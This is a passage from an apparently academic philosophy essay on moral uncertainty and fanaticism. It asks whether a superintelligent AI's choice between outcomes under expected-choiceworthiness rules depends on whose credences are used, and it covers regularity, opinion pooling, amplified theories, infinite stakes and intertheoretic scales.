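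The case against regularity rests largely on examples like a dart thrown at a board. The dart's centre must be less likely to land exactly on the vertical line through the middle than in any strip around that line, however narrow. No positive real number is small enough to be the chance of hitting the line, yet the dart could land there. Hájek, in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012), concludes that rationality doesn't require regularity, and argues that regularity conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action. Giving each line an infinitesimal credence would preserve regularity, but *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* shows that such credences must sometimes change when someone merely moves or rotates the set of outcomes.

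Amplifications create a similar case within ethics. If every amplification is a distinct theory, as MacAskill and colleagues hold, there are as many amplifications as positive real numbers, which is uncountably many. But at most a thousand incompatible theories can each have a credence of at least one in a thousand, at most a million can each have at least one in a million, and so on, so only countably many can have a credence above zero. Anybody whose credences are real numbers must therefore have zero credence in almost every individual amplification.

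But zeros of this sort don't keep high stakes out of the calculation. A person can have zero credence in an amplification of exactly 1,000 and still have a credence of 0.01 that the right figure is between 1,000 and 2,000, just as the dart has a decent chance of landing somewhere in a strip. To keep F out of the calculation, she needs zero credence in the whole range of its high-stakes versions. The dart example doesn't support that, because F isn't one of infinitely many equally likely alternatives. And if F is a form of hedonism, serious philosophers have defended its central claim for centuries.

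What regularity requires also depends on what "possible" means. Hájek discusses a logical and a metaphysical version, and *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* likewise notes that different choices of possible worlds give different norms. Many philosophers think that basic moral truths are necessary. If they're right and F is false, then F is false in every metaphysically possible world, so the metaphysical version doesn't require anyone to give it positive credence. The logical version still does, because F doesn't contradict itself. But someone who is unsure whether F is true can't use the metaphysical version to justify a credence of zero, because she would already have to know that F is false.

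### Infinitesimal credences

Ross's suggestion also allows an infinitesimal credence in F. If $S$ is finite, an infinitesimal credence multiplied by $S$ is still infinitesimal, so Y wins just as it does when the credence is zero.

If F's stakes are infinite, the choice between X and Y depends on which infinitesimal credence the designer has in F. Using the surreal numbers mentioned earlier, let F's stakes be $\omega$. A credence of $1/\omega$ makes F's contribution 1, which is less than M's 100, so Y has the higher expected choiceworthiness. A credence of $1/\sqrt{\omega}$ makes F's contribution $\sqrt{\omega}$, which is infinite, so X does. It's hard to see what could justify a designer in having one of these credences rather than the other.

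MacAskill and colleagues object that infinitesimals depart from standard Bayesianism, where credences are real numbers. They add that even if infinitesimal credences can be rational, it would be overconfident to have one in absolutism "despite the testimony of, for example, Kant and Anscombe", at least on some interpretations of their views. Easwaran also objects that an infinitesimal credence is almost as hard to raise as a credence of zero. Dividing an infinitesimal by an ordinary positive number gives another infinitesimal, so only evidence that had a zero or infinitesimal credence could make the theory credible. A person who gives F an infinitesimal credence instead of zero therefore avoids treating F as impossible, but is no more open to persuasion by ordinary evidence.

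These arguments concern the credences people ought to have, but someone may have a credence of zero whether or not she should. If the laboratory uses people's actual credences, some of them will be zero. If it uses the credences that the evidence supports, it will have to justify every zero.

### Dropping theories that someone knows to be false

Knowledge-first decision theory allows an agent to ignore any possibility she knows to be false, even if her credence in it is above zero. The victim of Pascal's Mugging plausibly knows that the stranger has no godlike powers, so she can keep her wallet. Baker considers a moral counterpart, in which an agent first discards every moral theory she knows to be false and then maximizes expected choiceworthiness over the rest.

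If this worked, it would matter a great deal whose credences are used. Idealized agents might know that F is false and choose Y, while designers who only doubted F would have to choose X. This could happen even if both groups had the same credence in F, since knowledge also depends on whether the belief is true and how well-founded it is.

Baker doubts that anyone knows enough. He gives three examples of high-stakes theories that may be true for all we know. One is absolutism. He thinks Kant's and Anscombe's testimony counts against claiming to know that absolutism is false, just as it counts against giving it a credence of zero. Another is longtermism, roughly the view that many present choices have extremely high stakes because they affect countless people in the future. It arguably follows from the total-welfare theory, which we also don't know to be false. This example is the closest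 to F.

His third example is amplifications. A theory and its amplification recommend the same actions for the same reasons, so nobody can refute the amplification by finding a case where it gives a worse verdict. The only remaining way to rule it out is by raw intuition about how much morality matters, and Baker doesn't think intuition can exclude every fanatical amplification. For example, if some form of contractualism is true, perhaps it's incredibly important to act in ways one can justify to each person.

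Baker adds an argument that he credits to Sebastian Liu, based on Timothy Williamson's idea that knowledge needs a margin for error. Someone glances into a hall that contains exactly fifty people and judges that there are at least fifty. She's right, but she would probably have judged the same if there had been forty-nine, so she doesn't know that there are at least fifty. Now suppose an amplification counts as fanatical when it multiplies a theory's stakes by at least $k$. Someone who rejects the amplification at exactly $k$ because it's fanatical would very likely have rejected the one at $k - 0.0000001$ for the same reason, even though that one isn't fanatical. Baker concludes that her belief that the amplification at $k$ is fanatical isn't reliable enough to be knowledge.

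This argument seems weaker than the one about intuition. The amplification just below $k$ isn't fanatical, but it could still be false, so a person who rejects it may be mistaken only in her reason for doing so. The argument also applies only close to the boundary. An amplification of $1{,}000k$ is far from any non-fanatical theory, so a margin for error doesn't prevent anyone from knowing that it's false. Baker needs only one example to show that knowledge doesn't exclude every fanatical amplification, but an example at the boundary is only just large enough to be fanatical. His point that amplifications share their originals' verdicts and explanations applies to the larger ones too.

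### Theories the designers leave out

Designers can program an AI with zero credence in a theory even when their own credence in it is above zero. Suppose they include M and nine other moderate theories, with credences that add up to 1. Their own credence in F is 2 per cent, but they left it out because they could not agree how to write it down. On their actual credences, F contributes 20 billion units when $S$ is a trillion, which gives X a much higher expected choiceworthiness than Y, but the program chooses Y because it omits F.

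Adding an entry for "some theory not on this list" doesn't fix the problem. The designers could give that entry a credence of 0.02, but it has no choiceworthiness values to multiply by 0.02. They could set its stakes to zero, which affects the comparison no more than omitting it would, or they could guess what the missing theories would recommend, which amounts to adding another theory.

A finite list can't include a separate entry for every amplification either. A list that contains utilitarianism with only one fixed unit gives zero credence to all the versions with larger units. The designers could use a continuous range of units instead, but they would have to decide where the range ends, and every amplification beyond that point would get zero credence.

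Ordinary computing can also produce zeros, because standard double-precision arithmetic rounds positive numbers below about $10^{-324}$ to zero. This would rarely matter at the finite stakes considered so far, but it would change the verdict for an infinite-stakes theory. A more mundane danger is a form that asks the designers for whole percentages. Someone with a credence of 0.001 in F would enter 0 per cent, and at stakes of a trillion units this rounding would turn X into Y.

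Whoever writes the list may therefore have more influence than anyone who argues about the credences of the theories on it. The laboratory could say it omitted F deliberately, to keep F from determining the AI's choices, but it would then be making a decision about the rule, and the AI's credences would no longer match the designers' beliefs.

### One person's credence among eight billion

If the laboratory uses humanity's credences, the outcome depends on how it pools them. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List 2014) compares several methods. It discusses factual questions, such as whether the climate will warm by more than a degree in twenty years, but the formulas apply equally to moral theories.

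Linear pooling averages people's credences, sometimes giving some people more weight than others. If everyone's credence gets some weight, the pool gives F zero credence only if every person does.

Now suppose that one person in 8 billion has a credence of 0.1 in F and everyone else has ruled it out. The pooled credence is

$$\frac{0.1}{8 \times 10^9} = 1.25 \times 10^{-11}$$

The threshold test favors X once $S$ exceeds about $8 \times 10^{12}$. If $S$ is $10^{13}$, F contributes 125 units against M's 100, so an AI that follows humanity's pooled credences must do X, which 7,999,999,999 people are certain is wrong.

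This person may be perfectly sincere. A strategic one could do more. If $S$ is only $10^{12}$, an honest report of 0.1 contributes 12.5 units and Y wins. By claiming to be certain of F she raises the contribution to 125 units, and X wins. Exaggerating her credence can only help her tenfold, because no credence exceeds 1. If people may also nominate theories, she can do better by proposing one on which X is $10^{20}$ units better than Y. At an honest 0.1, that theory contributes more than a billion units. (Someone on the other side could nominate an equally extreme theory that favours Y, which would make the verdict a contest between two people.)

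Giving her less weight would help, but at stakes of $10^{20}$ her weight would have to be below $10^{-17}$, about a ten-millionth of an equal share. Someone would also have to decide who counts as an extremist, and the main attraction of using humanity's credences was that nobody gets to make that decision.

Linear pooling is still popular for good reasons. Dietrich and List explain that it's the only method that satisfies two appealing conditions when there are more than two possibilities. If everyone has the same credences, the group must have them too, and the group's credence in a proposition must depend only on individuals' credences in that proposition. The second condition prevents anyone from manipulating the group's probability of snow, for example, by adding hail to the agenda. Adding a moral theory to the agenda likewise leaves the pooled credence in F unchanged, but it also adds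 new stakes to the sum, and those can change what the AI does.

Geometric pooling multiplies instead of adding. Treating each moral theory as a separate possibility $\omega$, the pooled credence is

$$P(\omega) = c \times P_1(\omega)^{w_1} \times P_2(\omega)^{w_2} \times \cdots \times P_n(\omega)^{w_n}$$

Here the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and $c$ rescales the results so that the pooled credences also add up to 1. If two people with equal weight have credences of 0.5 and 0.000001 in F, and the rest in M, linear pooling gives F about 0.25 and geometric pooling gives it about 0.001. With geometric pooling, one person with a high credence in F has little effect on the result if billions of others have very low credences in it.

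One person with zero credence in a theory can reduce the pooled credence in it to zero, though, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. If a single person on Earth rules F out, humanity's pooled credence in F is zero and Y wins at any stakes. Likewise, someone who is certain of F has zero credence in M, so if nobody else has ruled anything out, the pooled credence is zero in M and 1 in F. If one person is certain of F and another is certain of M, every theory gets zero and the formula breaks down. Dietrich and List avoid this by defining geometric pooling only for people who give every possibility positive credence.

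The veto is also oddly abrupt. A person who reports $10^{-100}$ instead of 0.01 lowers humanity's pooled odds on F by only about three millionths of one per cent, because her share of the exponent is so small. If she reports zero, the pooled credence in F falls to zero. The laboratory could replace each zero with a tiny positive number, but if most people reported zero, the pooled credence would roughly equal that number. At stakes of a trillion, replacing zeros with $10^{-12}$ would then lead to Y and $10^{-6}$ to X, so the designers would be choosing the verdict after all.

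A veto makes sense in one situation. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, derive support for the method from a common prior, meaning that everyone starts with the same credences and differs only because of the evidence they have since received. A person's zero would then show that her evidence had excluded a possibility, and the others should defer to it. People who give a moral theory zero credence have rarely come across such evidence. More often they were raised to find the theory unthinkable, or find it repugnant.

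Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be justified procedurally, as a fair representation of everyone's opinions, but not epistemically. Geometric pooling is epistemically justified when people share the same information, partly because it gives the same result whether they update on new shared evidence before or after pooling. When people's information is private, Dietrich and List favour multiplying credences without averaging them, since several people who have independently found evidence against something know more together than any one of them does.

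Multiplicative pooling can change the verdict even when nobody has a credence of zero. If six people each have a credence of 0.01 in F, linear and geometric pooling both give 0.01, and X wins when $S$ is a trillion. In the simplest version of multiplicative pooling, their odds of 1 to 99 multiply to about 1 in a trillion, and Y wins. But most arguments for and against moral theories are in books anyone can read, so treating six people's doubts as independent evidence would usually count the same arguments several times.

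The laboratory could represent the group's credence in F as a range, say from 0 to 0.1, instead of a single number. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of pooling methods, also covers imprecise probabilities of this kind. At stakes of a trillion, X has the higher expected choiceworthiness for every credence in that range above about one in ten billion. The laboratory would still need a rule for choosing when some credences in the range favor X and others don't.

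All these methods assume that people have a credence in F, but most of the world's population has never considered it. Pettigrew (2022) examines groups whose members have opinions about different sets of propositions, finds few existing proposals for pooling those opinions, and argues against four possible approaches before offering his own. Assigning a credence of zero to people who have never considered F would be a poor solution. Linear pooling would then only dilute the credences of people who have thought about F, but geometric pooling would give each person who hasn't thought about F a veto over it.

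### Whether idealized agents could be certain

A credence of exactly zero is easiest to justify for idealized agents. MacAskill and colleagues' appeal to Kant and Anscombe is persuasive because ordinary people can't be sure where such able philosophers went wrong. An agent who had examined every argument for absolutism and found the exact step at which each one fails would have much less reason to defer to them. If F turned out to contain a hidden contradiction, her only coherent credence in it would be zero.

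Without a contradiction, it's unclear how she would reach zero. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.01 in F and finds independent arguments that each cut her odds tenfold. After nine of them, her credence is about one in a hundred billion, low enough for her to choose Y when $S$ is a trillion. That is an important result of idealization, but no number of such arguments would bring her credence to zero, so if F's stakes were infinite she would still choose X.

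Idealization could also preserve credences of zero that nobody should have had. If it only adds evidence and arguments, a person who starts with zero credence in F will normally finish with zero, however much she learns. To avoid this, the designers would have to change some of her starting credences and specify which ones and by how much.

Even if a credence of zero is justified, the AI might not use it, because it can only estimate what idealized agents would believe. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that they would have a credence of zero in F, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that their credence would be 0.000001. If it averages over these two possibilities, it uses a credence of $10^{-8}$. F then contributes 10,000 units when $S$ is a trillion, and the AI chooses X, although it is nearly certain that the agents it is supposed to follow would choose Y. It would choose Y only if it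 were more than 99.99 per cent sure that their credence would be zero, and with infinite stakes it would have to be completely sure.

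## The reply that credences still decide the verdict

A critic can accept that all three credence holders have some credence in F and measure every theory on the same scale, but still deny that they must agree. They all chose X because F had stakes of a trillion units and no rival theory had stakes nearly as large. A real decision might not involve one theory with stakes so much larger than the others'.

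### Stakes of a fixed size

Suppose F's stakes are only 5,000 units, while M's are still 100. With the designers' credences, F contributes 3,000 units in favour of X and M contributes 40 in favour of Y. With humanity's credences, F contributes 50 and M contributes 99. With the idealized agents' credences, F contributes 0.005 and M almost 100. So the designers choose X and the other two groups choose Y, although all three have some credence in F.

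The agent's credence also decided the verdict in Baker's example of "barebones fanaticism", because someone with a tenth of her credence in the fanatical theory would have taken the other option. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) use "reckless" for almost exactly what Wilkinson means by "fanatical", and they note that even reckless people consider the probability before taking a risk for a given finite reward.

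A defender can answer that nobody expects a superintelligence to face stakes as low as 5,000. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, reports Bostrom's 2003 estimate that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could contain $10^{23}$ biological humans. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) by one in $10^{24}$ would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly. A $10^{-24}$ chance of saving $10^{23}$ people is worth only a tenth of a life in expectation, so the comparison presumably counts many generations. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, reports a later estimate by Bostrom of at least $10^{52}$ human lives in digital form. Even if that estimate has a 1 per cent chance of being right, raising the probability of such a future by $10^{-30}$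 is worth $10^{20}$ lives in expectation.

M's 100 units were arbitrary too, so suppose M's stakes are one unit for each of the roughly eight billion people now alive, and F's are one unit for each life in these estimates. X then wins at any credence above the threshold shown below.

| Lives at stake on F | Threshold if the choice settles the outcome | Threshold if the choice changes F's outcome by a probability of one in ten billion |
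|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁵² | 8 × 10⁻⁴³ | 8 × 10⁻³³ |

If the choice settles the outcome, all three holders' credences are far above the threshold on either estimate. A person who starts with a credence of 0.01 in F would need 12 independent arguments, each cutting her odds tenfold, to fall below the threshold for $10^{23}$ lives, and 41 to fall below the one for $10^{52}$. The thresholds are also far below any credence that people can report reliably. Nobody can tell by introspection whether her credence in a theory she finds absurd is $10^{-12}$ or $10^{-16}$. With $10^{23}$ lives at stake, the higher credence would lead to X and the lower one to Y, so the laboratory couldn't be sure which option follows from such a person's credences.

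The last column applies a point of Tarsney's about realistic decisions. Without her vote, a voter's candidate usually has some middling chance of winning, which her vote raises very slightly. Efforts to prevent human extinction are similar, since humanity has a fair chance of surviving with or without any one of them. If a laboratory could either help everyone alive for certain or raise the probability of the future F ranks highest by one in ten billion, F's effective stakes on the smaller estimate would fall from $10^{23}$ to $10^{13}$. The designers and humanity would still choose X, but the idealized agents, with their credence of 0.000001, would choose Y.

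This matters less if the choice has an equally small probability of affecting M's outcome, because both theories' stakes then shrink by the same factor and the threshold doesn't change. It also matters less for choosing the goal of a superintelligence that nobody could stop, because that choice would nearly settle the outcome. The objection from finite stakes therefore seems fairly weak for that choice, and stronger for the smaller decisions that AI developers make every week.

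### High-stakes theories on opposite sides

The size of the universe raises the stakes for other theories as well as F. On one such theory, G, total welfare matters as much as it does on F, but a good life needs friendship, knowledge and achievement. Hedonium has none of these, so on G a universe full of it is worthless. Option Y puts the resources that humanity doesn't need towards a variety of good things. G therefore favours Y for the same reason that F favours X, which is that there are a great many galaxies to use well or badly.

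Suppose that on G, Y is better than X by the same $S$ by which X is better on F. If $p_F$, $p_G$ and $p_M$ are a holder's credences in the three theories, the comparison becomes

$$EC(X) - EC(Y) = (p_F - p_G)S - p_M d$$

When $S$ is large, M's contribution hardly matters, and the verdict depends on whether $p_F$ is larger than $p_G$.

| Credence holder | Credence in F | Credence in G | X's lead when S = 10¹² |
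|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | 0.6 | 0.05 | about 550 billion |
| Humanity | 0.01 | 0.03 | about −20 billion |
| Idealized agents | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | about 999,000 |

The designers and the idealized agents choose X, and humanity chooses Y. Raising $S$ to $10^{20}$ or $10^{50}$ doesn't remove the disagreement, because it multiplies humanity's lead for Y along with the others' lead for X. This is a more serious objection than the one from finite stakes, since that disagreement disappeared once F's stakes were large enough, while this one grows as the stakes rise.

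Humanity's credence in F is 10,000 times that of the idealized agents, yet the idealized agents choose X and humanity doesn't. When the stakes are very large, the verdict depends on the ratio of a holder's credence in F to her credence in G. The designers think F is twelve times as probable as G, the idealized agents a thousand times, and humanity only a third as probable. If G's stakes were 100 times F's, F would have to be more than 100 times as probable as G for X to win. The designers would then switch to Y while the idealized agents stayed with X, so the verdict also depends on how the two theories' stakes compare on a common scale.

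A compromise wouldn't settle the disagreement. Suppose the laboratory had a third option, Z, which gives half the galaxies to the use that F ranks highest and half to the use that G ranks highest. If, on both theories, an option's value is the sum of the values of what happens in each galaxy, Z's expected choiceworthiness lies exactly halfway between X's and Y's, so Z can't beat both. A holder with credence 0.03 in G would give every galaxy to hedonium if their credence in F were 0.0301 and none if it were 0.0299, a difference too small for any survey of moral beliefs to detect reliably.

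Any two opposed theories with equal stakes make the verdict this sensitive to small differences in credence. With ordinary stakes, though, the 0.94 credence that both people have in M would normally decide the verdict, and the difference between 0.0301 and 0.0299 would not matter. Large stakes remove M's influence, so the verdict depends on which of the two small credences is larger.

### Credence in ever larger amplifications

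So far, F's stakes have been a single number. But if every amplification of F is a distinct theory, as MacAskill and colleagues hold, then F stands for infinitely many theories, and a person has to decide how much credence to give each one.

Here is a simple way to spread it. Number the versions 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let version $k$ have stakes of $2^k$, so that the stakes double at each step. Of her total credence in F, let the share that goes to version $k$ be $(1 - r)r^k$, where $r$ is a number between 0 and 1. Each version then gets $r$ times as much credence as the one before, and the shares add up to 1. On the supposition that some version of F is true, the expected stakes are

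$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-r)r^k \times 2^k = \frac{1-r}{1-2r} \qquad \text{if } r < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If $r$ is 1/4, credence falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step while the stakes double, and the expected stakes are 1.5. If $r$ is 1/2, credence halves as the stakes double, so each of the infinitely many versions contributes exactly 1/2 and the total has no limit. Just below 1/2, the expected stakes are very sensitive to $r$. They are 25.5 when $r$ is 0.49 and 250.5 when $r$ is 0.499.

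Two designers could both have a credence of 0.6 in F as a whole and still disagree. The one with $r = 1/4$ chooses Y, because F contributes 0.9 units against M's 40. The one with $r = 1/2$ chooses X, because F's contribution is infinite. Someone with a credence of one in a million in F would also choose X if her credence halved at each step. In this example, how fast credence falls among the very large amplifications matters more than the overall credence in F.

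It's hard to say what the right value of $r$ would be. The sum stays finite only if credence falls by more than half each time the stakes double. Baker's argument that an amplified theory does about as well as the original on simplicity and explanatory power gives no reason for credence to fall that fast. Intuition might give one, since it seems incredible that morality matters $2^{1000}$ times as much as people suppose. MacAskill and colleagues recommend dividing credence among amplifications much as one does among other ethical views, by consulting intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments, and by changing one's beliefs as little as new arguments require. That advice helps decide where most of the credence should go, but whether the sum is finite depends on amplifications that nobody has thought about individually.

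If the laboratory takes the linear average of the two designers' credences, every version contributes at least half of what it contributed for the designer with $r = 1/2$, so the sum of these infinitely many contributions still grows without limit. The same would happen if he were one person among eight billion, because each version's contribution would be minute but would never shrink from one version to the next. With geometric pooling, the pooled credence falls to about 0.35 of its previous value with each version, which gives expected stakes of about 2.2. The choice of pooling method could therefore settle the verdict here too.

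The designer with $r = 1/2$ in effect faces the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Every prize is finite, but the expected value is infinite. Beckstead and Thomas argue that people with reckless preferences will probably have to prefer any chance of such a gamble, however small, to any guaranteed finite reward. A collection of theories with finite stakes can therefore have the same effect as one infinite-stakes theory.

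Infinite expectations also lead to contradictions when an agent evaluates an option in parts. Russell describes a lottery in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and then creates 2 happy lives if heads came on the first flip, 4 if it came on the second, 8 if it came on the third, and so on. Two inferior lotteries have the same odds but create one life fewer at each step, so they create 1, 3 or 7 lives instead. The original seems better than either of them. But Russell uses one extra coin flip to link the inferior lotteries so that one of them always creates a single life and the other creates one less than twice the original's number. Together they always create twice as many lives as the original, the same total as two copies of it. An AI that judged distant galaxies one at a time would rank the original higher in each, but it would find no difference if it judged them together.

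MacAskill and colleagues accept that two people could have the same credences, except that every theory the first believes in is an amplified version of a theory the second believes in. Alone, they would reach the same verdicts, because multiplying every option's choiceworthiness by a constant doesn't change the ranking. But if the factor were 1,000 and they also disagreed about F, pooling their credences by averaging would give the first person's side of the disagreement 1,000 times as much influence as the second's. According to MacAskill and colleagues, which of these sets of credences a person has depends on which choiceworthiness properties exist in the actual world. If so, she may be unable to tell which set she has by examining her own beliefs.

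### Infinite stakes on both sides

The insensitivity claim is strongest when F's stakes are infinite, but only if no theory has infinite stakes on the other side. MacAskill and colleagues argue that nobody is entitled to assume this. In any real version of Doug's Lie, Doug should also have some credence in a view on which it's absolutely wrong to let the ten people die, so telling the truth might also be infinitely wrong. They think that for every option anyone ever faces, there is some credence that it's infinitely right and some that it's infinitely wrong. This makes the option's expected choiceworthiness undefined, which they say "simply breaks" the rule.

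Bostrom calls this problem infinitarian paralysis. None of the three credence holders would get a verdict. The choice of holder would indeed make no difference, but only because the laboratory would have no way to choose between X and Y.

An infinite universe could cause a related paralysis within a single theory, as the reply to Haggstrom suggested. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) find this problem in many theories that give great weight to the far future (*Longtermism in an Infinite World*). If F were one of these theories and ranked X and Y as equal, M could determine the verdict. If F did not compare them, the sum would again be undefined.

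A simple repair is to choose the option with the best chance of infinite value, after subtracting its chance of infinite disvalue. That means maximizing

$$p(+\infty) - p(-\infty)$$

Suppose X is infinitely good on F and infinitely bad on G, while Y has only finite choiceworthiness on every theory. Y's score is 0. X's score is $p_F - p_G$, which is 0.55 for the designers, −0.02 for humanity and 0.000000999 for the idealized agents. The repaired rule gives a verdict, but the verdict again depends on whose credences are used, with the same split as when F and G had equal finite stakes.

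Baker has another objection to the repair, which is that it gives an intolerable verdict in a case with three options. Two of the options each offer a tiny chance of infinite value, an even tinier chance of infinite disvalue, and otherwise an enormous but finite amount of extreme suffering. The third guarantees an astronomical but finite amount of the greatest good there is. The rule requires choosing one of the first two, because it ignores finite outcomes when infinite ones are possible. Baker also doubts that the rule would give sensible verdicts in practice, and thinks that even if it did, it would do so for the wrong reason.

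The rule would also be hard to apply. Beckstead and Thomas note that our actions presumably affect the probability of an infinite payoff, but that it often seems impossible to say what the effect is. Two people with almost identical moral credences could get opposite verdicts because their estimates differed by one in $10^{20}$.

Beckstead and Thomas also discuss a possible way out, which Bostrom calls an empirical stabilizing assumption. Perhaps the best way to reach an infinite payoff is to help our descendants survive and flourish, since a flourishing civilization would be well placed to discover one. That would count in favour of Y, and holders who disagreed about much else might accept it. But the assumption is less reassuring for a laboratory than for the rest of us, because a superintelligence could search for an infinite payoff without any humans.

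Surreal numbers offer a more precise fix. Ordinary infinity minus infinity is undefined, but in surreal arithmetic $\omega - \omega$ is 0, so opposite infinities can be added. If X is worth $\omega$ on F and $-\omega$ on G, its expected choiceworthiness is about $0.55\omega$ for the designers, $-0.02\omega$ for humanity and $0.000000999\omega$ for the idealized agents. This removes the paralysis, but the infinite-stakes theories still outweigh M, and the holders still disagree.

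Surreal numbers can also bring back insensitivity at a higher order of infinity. Suppose that on G, X is worth $-\omega^2$ instead of $-\omega$. Since $\omega^2$ is infinitely larger than $\omega$, G now outweighs F even for the idealized agents, whose credence is one in a billion in G and one in a million in F. All three holders now choose Y. But someone could then propose a theory on which X is worth $\omega^3$, and anybody with an ordinary positive credence in it would have to choose X. The verdict would depend on which theory assigned the largest infinity and on who had ruled that theory out.

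### What the credence holders still have in common

A defender of the insensitivity claim can best reply by giving up part of it. Credences can decide which high-stakes theory wins, but on a fanatical rule some high-stakes theory wins no matter whose credences are used. When $S$ is a trillion and G is in the calculation, M contributes 35 units for the designers, 96 for humanity and nearly 100 for the idealized agents. Deleting M wouldn't change any of their choices. M could change the choice only of someone whose credences in F and G were within about one in ten billion of each other.

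Beckstead and Thomas give an argument that supports this weaker claim without assuming that theories share a scale. They make three assumptions. Every theory in which a person has credence ranks simple gambles by expected utility; so do her own preferences; and if all those theories agree that one option is at least as good as another, she doesn't prefer the other. (If one of the theories also says that the first option is better, she must prefer it.) It follows from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions,

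$$u = \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2 + \cdots + \alpha_n u_n$$

with every weight greater than zero. If any of the $u_i$ is unbounded, $u$ is normally unbounded too, and her preferences are reckless. A different credence holder would presumably have different weights, but as long as they were all positive she would be reckless as well.

Beckstead and Thomas set aside what they call highly exceptional cases in which theories cancel each other out. If F and G were exact opposites with equal weights, they would cancel, and the moderate theories would determine the verdict. Otherwise, the weaker claim seems right for anyone who accepts the three assumptions. But that claim is only that a person will take extreme risks for some large enough finite reward, and it doesn't follow that the stakes in the laboratory's decision are large enough.

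It's also much less than the laboratory wanted to know, because the AI replaces humanity with hedonium if F wins but not if G wins. People told that some high-stakes theory will determine their future whoever is consulted would be unlikely to conclude that it doesn't matter whose credences the laboratory uses.

The holders might at least agree on what the AI should do first. Baker remarks that for anyone who accepts that the rule is true and fanatical, research into the relative plausibility of high-stakes theories becomes a top priority. Suppose, for example, that $S$ is a trillion and the AI could learn for certain which theory is true before choosing between X and Y. Under humanity's credences it would otherwise choose Y, so the information would help if F is true. Its expected value is $0.01 \times 10^{12}$, or 10 billion units. Under the designers' credences, the AI would otherwise choose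 X, and the expected value is about 50 billion. Under the idealized agents' credences it is only about 1,100, but still eleven times M's entire stakes. On any of these credences, the AI should investigate before it acts, unless the delay would be too bad according to F or G.

Baker expects the research to lead towards theories with ever larger infinities, and so out of philosophy and into comparative religion and mysticism. The research might never end. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite value can't be achieved. These descendants can either build an excellent but finite utopia or look for ways to achieve infinite value. If any chance of an infinite payoff outweighs every finite good, they will probably devote almost everything to the search and continue until they are completely certain that it's hopeless.

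But what the AI would have to investigate depends on which credences it uses. Baker says in a footnote that if the relevant probabilities are a person's actual credences, her top priority is introspection, to discover how much credence she has in each fanatical theory. An AI using its designers' actual credences would question the designers, and one using humanity's would have to question billions of people about theories most of them have never heard of. An AI using the credences that the evidence supports would study the theories themselves.

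## How theories are put on a common scale

Every calculation so far has compared F's stakes with M's, which is meaningful only if both theories measure choiceworthiness in the same unit. Neither theory specifies a common unit, and a different conversion between their units could move all three credence holders from X to Y.

MacAskill and colleagues show how much the choice of scale matters by comparing total and average utilitarianism. In a world of eight billion people, an extra unit of welfare raises the total by 1 and the average by one eight-billionth. If someone sets the scale by assuming that the two theories have equal stakes in a world with only one person, total utilitarianism's stakes in the real world are about eight billion times larger, and it wins almost every disagreement about population. If she instead assumes equal stakes in a world of $10^{100}$ people, average utilitarianism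 wins, because its stakes in the real world are about $10^{90}$ times larger.

She might use something that two theories agree about as the unit, but the exchange rate between the theories can then depend on which case she chooses. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree, for example, that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug would give each of two people nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If both people are 16, saving one is worth $\sqrt{25} - \sqrt{16} = 1$ to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If both are 64, the prioritarian's figure falls to about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units.

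### A scale outside every theory

On the universal-scale account, which MacAskill and colleagues defend, degrees of choiceworthiness exist independently of any particular theory, much as masses do. Two moral theories can disagree about how wrong a lie is while using the same scale, just as two people can disagree about how many kilograms a stone weighs. F's stakes are then a definite multiple of M's, whether or not anyone knows what it is.

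To find the multiple, a person has to decide which version of each theory to believe. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Sophie, who thinks her family matters more than strangers but begins to suspect that everyone matters equally. If she is moved by how arbitrary it is that these people are her family, she should mostly believe a version on which every stranger matters as much as her family did. If the simplicity of treating everyone alike moves her instead, she should mostly believe a version on which everyone matters only as much as strangers did. The first version is an amplification of the second.

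Arguments about rights can also distinguish amplifications of a theory. Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel object that utilitarianism denies people the dignity that comes from having rights. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a utilitarian could say either that nobody has rights, or that everyone has a right not to be killed and an equally strong right to be saved. Both versions would imply that the same acts are right, but people would matter more on the version with rights.

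This affects the argument about credence holders, which assumed that $S$ was the same for all three. If $S$ depends on which version of F a holder believes, and the version depends on why she takes F seriously, two holders can have the same credence in F but different values of $S$. When $S$ is a trillion, dividing it by a thousand doesn't change humanity's verdict, because a billion is still far above the threshold of 9,900. But if one group's reasons gave an $S$ of 5,000 and another's gave 5,000,000, the first group would choose Y and the second X, even if both had humanity's credence of 0.01.

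The account also depends on a view about what morality is, because someone who doubts that moral properties exist has little reason to think that they come in amounts. MacAskill and colleagues find it odd to accept moral facts while doubting moral properties, but they grant that people should keep some credence in views on which choiceworthiness is only a matter of how options compare. Theories that depend on such views may not fit on the scale.

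### When theories share no unit

Sceptics about comparisons deny that different moral theories ever share a unit. On their view, "F's stakes are a trillion times M's" has no definite meaning, like a claim that one person's age is greater than another's height. If they are right, there is no fact about whether F is a high-stakes theory relative to M, so the insensitivity claim can't be stated for F and M.

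MacAskill and colleagues answer that sceptics can't account for people's clear intuitions about many comparisons and have given no compelling general argument for their view. It seems hard to give up the intuition that a lie matters more if Kant is right than a little awkwardness does if Bentham is right. But some pairs of theories may still be incomparable, and F and M could be one of them.

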